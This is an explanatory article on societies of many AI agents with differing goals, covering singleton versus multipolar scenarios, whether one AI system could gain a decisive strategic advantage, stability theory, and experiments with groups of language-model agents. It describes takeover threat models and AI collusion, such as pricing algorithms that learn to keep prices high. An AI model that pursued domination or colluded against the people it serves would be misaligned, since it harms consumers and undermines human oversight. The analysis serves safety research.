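# Societies of Many Advanced AI Systems with Different Goals: Stability, Power and Control

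## What it means for many AI systems with different goals to share a society

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of what can go wrong when several artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in one environment and respond to one another. Most safety research studies whether a single system does what its makers want. That leaves open how many systems will behave together when they belong to different companies, governments and individuals who want different things. Researchers studying this question borrow heavily from game theory, economics and international relations, because those fields have long studied parties that answer to no common authority.

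### Agents and their objectives

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through actions such as buying, negotiating or running software, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent's principal, as defined in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. An agent's objective is what it reliably acts to bring about, whether or not its makers intended it. Alignment is how much weight that objective gives to what humans want.

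The simplest reason AI systems have different goals is that their owners give them different instructions. A shop's agent seeks a low wholesale price and the supplier's agent seeks a high one, even if both run on copies of the same model. Developers also choose different training data and reward different behaviour, so two agents told to get a good price may differ in how readily they bluff or walk away. Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. For example, a developer might want a purchasing agent to keep a factory supplied, but train it on records in which the cheapest supplier was always the most reliable. The agent may learn to minimise price instead. Both goals would lead to the same purchases until a cheap but unreliable supplier entered the market.

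Better alignment would remove only some of these differences. Even if every agent serves its own principal faithfully, the agents' goals will conflict wherever their principals' goals do, so Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict. Agents' goals may also change after release. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on worlds with many powerful systems, describes a selection effect in which an AI system that devotes part of its effort to helping humans falls behind one that devotes all of its effort to its own expansion.

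### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how concentrated power might become. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts the singleton with the multipolar scenario, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17* summarise as one where no single agent takes over the world. In a multipolar world, no single AI system, firm or state can impose its will on all the others.

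The number of AI systems is not enough to tell whether a world has a singleton. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine, and Bostrom allows it to contain many kinds of agents with different goals, much as a liberal state does. Millions of AI agents with conflicting goals could exist under a singleton, provided that one authority could overrule them all. Conversely, a single model might do most of the world's work without creating a singleton. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that a company could adapt versions of its AI to different buyers' goals and sell them to many organisations. The copies would then serve much of society without acting as a unit.

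The distinction matters because the two worlds carry different dangers. Bostrom argues that a singleton could end arms races and other coordination problems that rival powers may fail to solve, but that if it turns bad, the whole civilisation does too, with no better-run neighbour to overtake it or take in its emigrants. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge several powers to be safer for humans. They imagine that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single ruler would then have only that 10% chance, while a large population would contain roughly one aligned system in ten, perhaps enough to advocate for human interests. They add that lasting war among the systems must be rare, since humans could be casualties. The argument also requires each system's chance of alignment to be roughly independent of the others'. If a handful of developers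 make all the systems by similar methods, nearly all of them may share the same flaw, and the aligned tenth may not exist.

### Whether one system would dominate

To dominate, a system or its owner would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the leader's capability must double in much less time than its lead over the closest competitor. If both improve at the same steady rate, a lead of *L* months and a doubling time of *d* months make the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the runner-up. With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader is only twice as capable, which is far too little for world domination. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would allow about 17 doublings and make the leader more than 100,000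 times as capable.

Recent leads in AI capability have been short. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the group's capability index for roughly a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* estimates that training a successor model takes three to six months, so a typical lead leaves time to train one or two new generations. However, the index dates a lead from a model's public release, and a laboratory may keep a stronger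 model to itself. A system that learned continuously, or improved the software around it without retraining, could also advance faster than the training cycle suggests.

A lead is worth little unless the leader can use it before its rivals are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race in which one system prevails if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is the delay between the start of the leader's rise and the start of its rival's. In their worked example an attack takes 100 units of time, the lag is 51 and a defence takes 50. Since 100 is less than 101, the attack lands just before the defence is ready and one system is left. Now let scarcer resources slow both attack and defence by half. The attack takes 150 units, the lag and the defence together take 126, and both systems survive. The time a system needs to reach full strength drops out of the comparison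 because the model gives both sides the same figure. That result is fragile, though. Bostrom expects a faster rise to widen the gap in ability between the projects, and a wider gap would presumably shorten the attack.

The simple model also assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that no bargain could avert the fight. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the leader weigh the consequences of a failed attack, such as lost trade or retaliation, it may hold back even when it would probably win. They think these consequences plausibly become more severe as the number of rivals grows. On computer attacks, they read the existing literature as favouring the attacker when both sides invest little, though the advantage may shift towards the defender as investment grows. In 2026, defenders had some time to prepare because partners of the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos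 Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model. This count is only weak evidence about who would win, because a disclosed flaw may not have been repaired everywhere.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether a country that leads in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone, by outgrowing everyone else. Two economies on the same exponential path keep their relative sizes, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the leader pulls away. For example, if the leader's output follows the curve 1/(*T* − *t*), which climbs without limit as the date *T* approaches, and the follower is on the same curve one year behind, the leader is 1.1 times as large as the follower ten years before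 *T*, twice as large one year before, and 13 times as large one month before. No real economy would follow such a curve to its end, so the size of the lead depends on how long the acceleration lasts. Forethought concludes that a leader could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that AI will be so exceptional. In a reply that Grace published with her notes, he says that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain by selling them widely. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarises this position, including the expectation that coalitions would counterbalance a frontrunner, and argues against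 it. As long as each generation of models takes months to train, the measured leads make several powers more likely than one. A singleton could still form later. Bostrom judged in 2005 that one would more likely than not form eventually, but he gave no date.

### Stability, power and restraint

If the world stays multipolar, it matters whether the society settles after a shock, who holds power in it, and whether anyone could restrain the AI systems without doing great harm. These questions need separate answers. For example, a market run by AI agents could be stable while one firm collects all the gains, and a government could have full legal authority over agents that it cannot switch off without stopping payments and electricity.

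Stability has several meanings. In one sense, a society is stable if its behaviour returns to a steady pattern after a shock instead of cycling or swinging endlessly. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) define two other kinds, using game theory to study when states can coexist with no government above them. System stability means that no state risks losing its sovereignty or, in a society of AI systems and their owners, that no party is eliminated. Resource stability means that shares of wealth and power change only because some economies grow faster than others, so if no economy grows, the shares stay the same.

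A small example shows how the three differ. Firms A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a region's computing power. In the first month, the agents of B and C force A to give up ten percentage points and split them equally, which leaves the firms with 30, 40 and 30 per cent. A and C then do the same to B, which changes the shares to 35, 30 and 35. A and B then do it to C, which returns the shares to 40, 35 and 25, and the cycle repeats. No firm is eliminated, so the society has system stability, but it lacks resource stability and never settles. If A and B had instead taken everything C owned in the second month and then left each other alone, the society would have settled immediately but lost system stability. A society can also have resource stability without settling, for example if prices keep swinging while each firm's share stays the same.

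The concept of a Nash equilibrium, from game theory, helps in analysing such cases. It is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and the reverse is also true, so both conventions are equilibria. An equilibrium may be bad for everyone in it, and parties that are still learning may never reach one.

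The disagreement point is what each party would get if bargaining failed. Suppose two agents can earn 100 together by pooling their principals' data centres, while alone one would earn 30 and the other 10. Agreement creates a gain of 60, and if they split that gain equally, they end with 60 and 40. If the first agent then finds an outside offer worth 50, the gain from agreement shrinks to 40, and splitting it equally leaves them with 70 and 30, even though the joint project still earns 100. Leverage is what one party can withhold from another, or the loss it can impose, if they fail to agree. It works by shifting the disagreement point, so a party can hold a great deal of power without carrying out a threat.

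### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In one experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a now-outdated model, on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This shows that conventions that are safe on their own can be dangerous when combined, but the failure rate is not an estimate of accidents on real roads because the researchers built the conflict into the training.

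Conflict, in the broad sense used here, arises when agents with different but partly overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. War is an obvious example. A smaller one is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant did this, restaurants would turn people away while reserved tables stayed empty.

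Collusion is cooperation between AI systems at the expense of others, with or without an explicit agreement. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and researchers found that adoption raised margins by 28% in duopolies, where only two sellers compete. This is the strongest of the three examples because it comes from a real market. The programmers didn't need to conspire, because an algorithm that adjusts prices to increase profit can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

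Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, because the systems will get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from what the systems are trying to achieve, and more capable systems will achieve more of it.

### AI agents in late 2026

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, although such groups already traded assets worth millions of dollars and recommended actions to military commanders. As of December 2026, people routinely use teams of agents for work. Several developers in the United States and China supply the models, and users can adapt the open-weight ones for their own purposes. An agent negotiating a purchase may therefore face a similarly capable agent that was built by a different developer and acts for a different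 principal.

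## Why many systems that adapt to one another may never settle

A group of AI agents can keep oscillating after a shock even if every agent responds sensibly and they all want the same thing. This can happen because the agents adapt at the same time, so each agent's correction changes the situation the others are correcting for.

### Overcorrection

Suppose three agents each run a data centre and want their total electricity use to match the supply. The total is 10 megawatts too high. Each agent cuts its own use by 10, so the total falls by 30 and ends up 20 too low. Each agent then adds 20, which leaves the total 40 too high. The error doubles and changes sign every round.

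If *n* agents each correct a share *k* of the error, one round multiplies the error by 1 − *nk*, so the error shrinks only if *k* is below 2/*n*. The three agents could each correct a third of the error, which would remove it in one round. They could also fix their roles so that one agent makes the whole correction and the other two make none. But a partial correction has to suit the size of the group. If each agent corrects half the error, three agents reduce it from 10 to −5 to 2.5, while five agents increase it from 10 to −15 to 22.5.

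People overcorrect too. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, asked groups of 2 to 17 people to pick numbers that added up to a hidden target, without talking to one another. When the players learned the size of the error after each round, groups of two or three needed about 4 rounds on average, and groups of ten or more needed about 11. The larger groups' totals swung more widely. Many members of these groups kept their number unchanged while others adjusted, and nobody divided the error evenly, even when the group size divided it exactly. Large groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted finished sooner.

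Overcorrection doesn't depend on a shared goal. In the Cournot model of competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. With a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, a firm does best to cut its output by half of any increase in its rivals' total output. Suppose every firm is producing 10 units more than its equilibrium output. With two firms, each responds to its rival's 10 extra units by moving to 5 below equilibrium, then 2.5 above, and the market settles. With three firms, each moves to 10 below, then 10 above, and so on forever. With four, the errors grow from 10 to 15 to 22.5. Puu (2006) credits this result to a 1959 note by the economist Theocharis.

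Later work found several ways to prevent this instability. Ibrahim (2021) reports that the market stays stable as firms join if each firm adjusts only slightly, and that limits on firms' capacity can also keep it stable. In the example above, "slightly" means closing less than 4/(*n* + 1) of the gap each period, which is 80% for four firms but only 10% for 39. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) shows that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors may widen the range of conditions in which the market settles. A market would lose that benefit if most firms bought the same pricing agent.

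### How size and connections affect stability

The mathematical ecologist Robert May asked in 1972 whether large, complex systems tend to be stable. He imagined many parts, such as species, that would each recover from a disturbance if left alone, and then connected them at random. Each connection could help or harm the part it affected. For a large system, May's criterion for stability is

σ√(*SC*) < 1,

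where *S* is the number of parts, *C* is the connectance (the probability that any two parts interact) and σ is the typical strength of an interaction. The 1 on the right is the rate at which each part recovers by itself. With a strength of 0.4 and a connectance of 0.5, a system of 10 parts scores 0.89 and is stable, while a system of 20 parts scores 1.26 and is unstable. The formula is only approximate for systems this small.

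*SC* is roughly the number of connections per part, so the criterion limits connections per part rather than size. At a strength of 0.4, the limit is 6.25. The 10-part system has about five connections per part and the 20-part system about ten. If the larger system also had only five, its score would be 0.89, the same as the smaller system's. Faster recovery also helps stability. Allesina and Tang (2012) replace the 1 with a self-regulation rate *d*, so the 20-part system would be stable if each part recovered at a rate of 1.5.

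The criterion concerns small disturbances near an equilibrium. A system that fails it moves away from that equilibrium but doesn't necessarily collapse, since it may cycle, wander or settle at another equilibrium. Many large natural systems also persist. Jacquet (2016) points out that tropical forests and coral reefs are highly complex, which is hard to reconcile with May's prediction.

Part of the explanation is that ecosystems aren't random. Allesina and Tang's *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* found that predator–prey relationships stabilise a system, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. When prey become more common, predators multiply and bring their numbers back down. When two species benefit each other, growth in one encourages growth in the other, which feeds back to the first. An economy in which AI firms buy from and invest in one another contains many reinforcing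 loops like this. Realistic structure doesn't always help, though, as the paper also found that imposing a realistic food web made predator–prey systems less likely to be stable.

### Learning in games with many players

The parts in May's model respond mechanically, but the players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) learn from experience and try to increase their own payoffs. The researchers generated games at random, held the payoffs fixed and let the players learn over many rounds.

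Each player keeps a score for every action it could take. After each round, it updates the score by

new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff,

where the payoff is what that action would have earned on average against the other players' current behaviour. The memory loss α sets how quickly old results fade. If α is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago keeps 35% of its original weight, and if α is 0.01, it keeps 90%.

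The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores. If one of two actions scores a point higher than the other, the player picks it half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

A third parameter, Γ, describes how closely the players' payoffs agree. When Γ is −1, the payoffs always sum to zero, so one player's gain is a loss for the others. When Γ is 0, the payoffs are unrelated. When Γ is at its maximum, one less than the number of players, all players receive the same payoff as each other in every outcome.

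What matters most is the ratio α/β, which compares how quickly players forget with how sharply they choose. When it is large, players settle on the same stable outcome wherever they start, and this holds whether their interests agree or conflict. When it is small, the result depends on Γ:

| Payoffs | Typical behaviour when players remember well and choose sharply |
|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ below 0) | Mostly chaos: behaviour never settles or repeats |
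| Unrelated (Γ near 0) | Often cycles that repeat without end |
| Shared (Γ well above 0) | Players settle, but on one of several outcomes, depending on where they start |

Players with weakly shared interests can also behave erratically for a long time and then suddenly settle. In the chaotic games, quiet periods alternate with volatile ones, so a long quiet period is poor evidence that a group has settled permanently.

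More players make a single stable outcome harder to reach. When payoffs are unrelated and there are very many possible actions, reaching one requires α/β to exceed √(*e*(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players, *e* is about 2.72 and β is rescaled to suit the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. Each extra player further changes the payoffs that everyone else is trying to learn. Unrelated changes partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of other players, much as in May's criterion. Forgetting counters these changes by pulling each player back towards choosing evenly among its actions, and larger groups need a stronger pull to settle.

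For large groups, this result comes from calculation rather than simulation. A game with ten players and ten actions each would need 100 billion random payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated only games with two to five players. The simulations agreed well with the theory for two players with 50 actions each, but less well for five players with four actions each, which the researchers attribute to the small number of actions.

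When players settle because they forget past results, they reach a Nash equilibrium only in the limit where memory loss goes to zero, as Sanders and colleagues note. With more memory loss, players could do better by changing their strategies, but they forget too quickly to learn this. Developers generally want agents that use long records and pick the best available action. If AI agents learned the way these players do, those two qualities would move them out of the region with one stable outcome.

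### Who interacts with whom

The players in this model receive randomly drawn payoffs, whereas AI agents' payoffs come from contracts, prices and physical limits. The players also update scores by a fixed formula, but a language model can change its behaviour after reading one message. Each player's payoff depends directly on every other player, which is rarely true in an economy. Sanders and colleagues caution that they studied only one family of learning rules and only games with many actions.

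*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) relaxes this last assumption. Its agents learn by a similar rule, but each plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour in a network. An exploration rate *T* sets how often agents try actions other than the one that looks best. Hussain and Belardinelli found that stability depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. They simulated 50 agents playing a version of rock-paper-scissors. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for the agents to settle. When every agent played against all 49 others, they needed a much higher rate to settle.

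That analysis assumes random payoffs and the same number of neighbours for everyone. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved a result that needs neither assumption. Learning settles on a single outcome if each agent's exploration rate exceeds

(the most that one neighbour can change the agent's reward for an action) × (its number of neighbours).

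If one neighbour can change an agent's reward by at most 0.1, agents in a ring are guaranteed to settle at any rate above 0.2, however many there are. In a group of 101 agents who all interact, the guarantee requires a rate above 10, which would make their choices almost random. If one of two actions is worth one unit more than the other, an agent picks the better one 99% of the time at a rate of 0.2 but only 52% of the time at a rate of 10. Agents might still settle at lower rates, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

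Systems with directly opposed interests settle more easily than systems with mixed ones. Hussain and colleagues proved that if every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any positive amount of exploration is enough for the whole network to settle. In Hussain and Belardinelli's random games, agents needed more exploration to settle as their payoffs moved from opposed to unrelated. Most dealings between firms mix conflict and cooperation, so the zero-sum guarantee would cover few of them.

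These results imply that whether a society of AI agents settles depends more on how its markets connect the agents than on how many agents there are. Millions of agents might settle if each dealt with only a few partners. A few hundred might not if they all reacted to one exchange, because a shared price can connect agents that never deal with each other directly.

### Crowded routes and data centres

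Congestion games model situations in which many users share resources and each resource works less well as more of them use it. The standard example is traffic on two roads, but the same model could describe AI agents dividing their computing jobs between two data centres. Learning should be easy here because everyone wants to avoid crowding, and learners that adjust slowly do settle on a split at which both options work equally well.

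In the usual model, agents move towards the cheaper option each round, and a larger difference in cost produces a larger move. If *x* is the share of agents at the first data centre and *b* is the share at which costs are equal, the share in the next round is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))).

*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) gives the condition for settling from any mixed starting point as *a* ≤ 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), where *a* is the size of the population multiplied by how strongly each agent reacts.

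Suppose costs are equal when 30% of agents use the first data centre, so the limit on *a* is about 9.5, and 40% use it now. If *a* is 5, the share moves to 29% and then 30%. If the population quadruples and each agent reacts as before, *a* becomes 20. The share then drops to 8%, jumps to 87% and falls below 0.01%. As with the three electricity managers, corrections that are sensible in a small group overshoot when many more agents make them.

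Letting agents change how fast they learn does not always prevent chaos in large populations. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves this for agents that take smaller steps when one route has been clearly better on average, and larger steps when the routes look alike and there is less to lose by exploring. There are infinitely many starting points such that the population's paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

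The proof covers only learning rates that vary within fixed bounds and never shrink to zero, so it doesn't rule out stability for agents whose learning keeps slowing. Proving this kind of chaos, called Li–Yorke chaos, also doesn't show how common the chaotic starting points are.

Mixing fast and slow learners doesn't guarantee that a system will settle either. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models groups of agents that choose between two options, learn at different speeds and start with different habits. The population settles if all the groups learn slowly enough, but becomes chaotic if they all learn fast enough and the two options have different costs. In one simulation, 999 types of agent were still behaving erratically after 20,000 rounds.

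Bielawski and colleagues proved that the share using each option, averaged over time, approaches its equilibrium value even when the population never settles. An overseer who checked only monthly averages would therefore mistake a fluctuating market for a balanced one. In the data-centre example, a share that alternates between 10% and 50% has the same average as one that stays at 30%, but total costs are 19% higher.

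A society might also recover from small shocks but not from large ones. In Metaxas and Sapsis's model, the agents also share and update a belief about the risk of a rare disaster at one of the two resources. In some conditions, the balanced split is stable against small disturbances, but other starting points lead to endless cycles or chaos, so a large enough shock could move a settled population into permanent swings.

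### Agents that reason about one another

None of these proofs applies directly to agents that work out what others will do before acting. Reasoning can prevent overcorrection. If the three electricity managers know that there are three of them and that they all think alike, each can correct a third of the error without communicating. They could also agree on who will act.

Reasoning can also reduce swings, because joining a rush is unprofitable. When 87% of jobs crowd into the first data centre in the example above, a job there costs about 16 times as much as a job at the other one. An agent that predicted the rush would gain by choosing the other centre. A few such agents would make the rush smaller, but too many would create a new rush to the other centre.

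Whether agents settle therefore depends largely on whether they can tell how many others are responding, and how. Suppose each electricity manager expects the other two to deal with the error and does nothing. The total stays 10 too high. If each then expects the others to do nothing again and makes the full correction, the total ends up 20 too low, so thinking one step further replaces one error with another. Groups of language models behaved somewhat like this in the number-guessing game. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) found in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* that models often reasoned about the other players' strategies and still overshot.

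Forecasts can also become wrong because people act on them. In the El Farol bar problem, which inspired Bielawski and colleagues' model, people want to visit a bar only if less than 60% of the population goes. If everyone predicts a quiet night, the bar fills up. In simulations where agents forecast attendance from past weeks, average attendance approaches 60%, but the agents never stop revising their forecasts. Puu similarly argues that firms in Cournot markets generally can't learn the cycles they create, because acting on a pattern changes it. The bar problem has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent goes with a probability of 60%, but to reach it by reasoning, the agents must all work out the same solution and trust the others to follow it. In complicated games with many equilibria, they would also have to choose the same one.

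Self-defeating forecasts do the most damage when everyone makes the same one, and copies of one model may well do that. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models understood their teammates in the cooperative card game Hanabi. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate who had received a hint, three other copies made the same mistake 41% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 78%. Most of this overlap in mistakes arose because some teammates were hard for any model to read, so using different models would remove only part of it.

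## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

The players in the last section's models mostly follow fixed formulas, so those models don't show how groups of language models will behave. Some experiments track such groups round by round and show directly whether their behaviour settles. Others compare a group's final result with a single agent's, which measures how well the group worked but not how much its behaviour fluctuated. In most of these experiments, every agent in a group is a copy of the same model.

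### Overreaction

Maini and colleagues ran the number-guessing game with groups of 2 to 17 language models and compared them with Roberts and Goldstone's human groups. They measured how much a group's total changed in response to its last error, expressed as a slope. A slope of −1 would correct the error exactly. Human groups averaged −0.77 and model groups averaged −1.39. At these averages, a human group that was 10 too high would end up 2.3 too high, while a model group would end up 3.9 too low.

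That overreaction is too small to make the swings grow, yet many model groups failed to hit the target within the 15 rounds allowed. One likely reason is that the models kept changing their numbers even when the total was nearly right. In human groups of ten or more, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer people to coordinate. No model did this. Unlike most model groups, human groups also got faster over successive games.

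When players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, groups of two or three copies of a model needed fewer rounds on average (6.7 to 9.0) than small human groups (9.3). The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often. Groups often solved the most games at an intermediate stage of this training, when players sometimes kept their numbers and sometimes changed them. The main comparison used DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the size of the gap between models and people is a poor guide to current systems.

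### Crowding onto one server

Agents running on newer models can also swing together from one option to another. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one computing job each. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B could complete two, so a good split would have finished all the jobs in two rounds. When agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see the previous round's requests and rejections, all 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected then switched to B, and the eight still waiting returned to A. All 12 groups followed this pattern and needed four rounds. When agents could not see the counts, those rejected mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

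Agents also need information to notice change, so hiding it isn't a general remedy. In another version, A was out of order for two rounds and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In one set of trials, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74% of their deadlines without the counts and 20% with them. The counts helped because a single success at A was enough to show the other agents that it was working again.

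The same news of a success could also draw too many agents to one server. In a test of the final round, nine jobs remained and the two servers could complete eight of them, six at A and two at B. The researchers showed every agent a record of one successful request at A. Agents running on Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent nearly all their requests to A, which completed six jobs while B stood idle. If all the others chose A, an agent had a six-in-nine chance of success there but was certain to succeed at B. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake by favouring B, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Sol and Opus ran at a medium reasoning setting, so crowding isn't limited to models that answer with little thought.

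This happened because the agents were too alike. Copies of a model that read the same prompt choose A with the same probability, and if that probability is close to 100%, they all go to A. The nine agents would have done better even by choosing at random, completing 7.4 jobs on average if each had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. Groups of nine Sol agents completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all the agents in a group saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The agents chose A almost equally often in the two conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the gain came from how the choices were spread within each group. In a related test, identical Sol agents acted differently depending on their number. They never chose B when it was below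 0.7, and chose B two-thirds of the time when it was higher.

Gemini agents improved in the same way, but Haiku and Luna agents chose A almost regardless of their numbers. Haiku agents needed an explicit rule, which raised their average to about 7.5 jobs by sending those with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Haiku and Luna agents still favoured A when capacity was plentiful, with six jobs left instead of nine or one more round to finish them, but the crowding then did no harm.

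### Swings along a supply chain

Supply chains provide some of the best evidence that AI agents can be steadier than people. In the beer game, a standard exercise in management research, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next stage up. Each pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't fill. Deliveries take time, and players normally see only their own stock and their immediate customer's orders. Small changes in demand tend to become large swings in orders by the time they reach the manufacturer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

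In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran chains of four language-model agents for 20 periods and repeated each set-up 32 times. The variance of orders, a measure of how widely they swung, averaged 39 for DeepSeek-V3 and 58 for GPT-4.1. It averaged 1,148 and 8,434 in two earlier studies with human players, but a few very unstable human groups produced most of that difference. The median was 19 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for GPT-4.1, compared with 20 and 31 in the human studies. The models therefore avoided extreme failures, but a typical chain of these models was only slightly more stable than a typical human one. Chains of the stronger reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 had lower medians, of 12 and 14.

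The agents still produced the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each stage up the chain, even though they knew that customer demand would stay within a fixed range. Like people, they gave too little weight to stock they had already ordered but not yet received, so they ordered again. A simple mechanical rule that tracked recent demand and counted incoming deliveries produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. When the agents could see stock levels and backlogs along the whole chain, the median variance for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 19 to 11.

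### Groups that settle

Language models often agree quickly on a shared choice when they benefit from making the same one. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 24 agents met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same name from a list of ten letters. Each agent had a record of only its last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the group agreed on a single name, in three cases within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, which are all now old.

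These groups also developed preferences that no agent showed on its own. Agents with no history picked each of two names about equally often, yet the groups settled on one of them more often than the other. The difference came from how agents responded to failure. In one case, after failing with both names, agents returned to the name they had tried first 85% of the time if it was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. This gave M an advantage that grew with each meeting. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers, argues that inspecting every agent could miss such a preference. This is true if the agents are tested with no history, but also testing them with different past meetings could reveal the preference.

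Once the agents agreed on a name, they kept it indefinitely if nobody challenged it. When the researchers added enough agents that always used the other name, the whole group switched, and the less favoured name was easier to overturn. So a committed minority can suddenly overturn a settled convention if it is large enough. A stable pattern isn't necessarily a good one, since simulated sellers have also settled on high prices without communicating.

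The pre-registered experiment in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) also found sudden switches. Pre-registered means that Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before the runs. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position paid the highest ordinary reward, another paid a bonus for doing what an overseer wanted, and agents earned a little extra for staying with their neighbours. The theory under test predicted that

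average distance from the overseer's position ∝ *V* × *g*/γ,

where *V* measures how widely the agents are spread, *g* is the strength of the ordinary reward and γ is the bonus. Under this theory, a slightly larger bonus would bring the group slightly closer.

The test could not confirm or refute the formula, which requires agents to stay spread out, because they gathered in all 72 runs. Whenever the bonus exceeded the highest ordinary reward, all 20 agents took the overseer's position in every measured round. When the bonus was smaller, they usually gathered at or near the position with the highest ordinary reward. Near the boundary between these outcomes, chance could decide where they gathered. With a bonus of 6 and a highest ordinary reward of 8.4, the agents ended near the highest-reward position in seven runs and near the overseer's in one.

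Small changes in incentives could therefore have no effect until one of them moved the whole group. But the agents all had the same payoffs and gained by gathering, so one would expect good reasoners to behave this way. Qian did not test agents with different objectives, but suggests they might stay more spread out.

Behaviour can also settle while wealth becomes more unequal. In Qian's other experiment, three agents bet against one another for 40 rounds, and the winners shared the pool. One agent's information was always right, another's was right 90% of the time and the third's 75%. If *G* is the growth rate of an agent's wealth and *I* is the amount of information it has, the theory predicts that

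*G*₁ − *G*₂ = *I*₁ − *I*₂.

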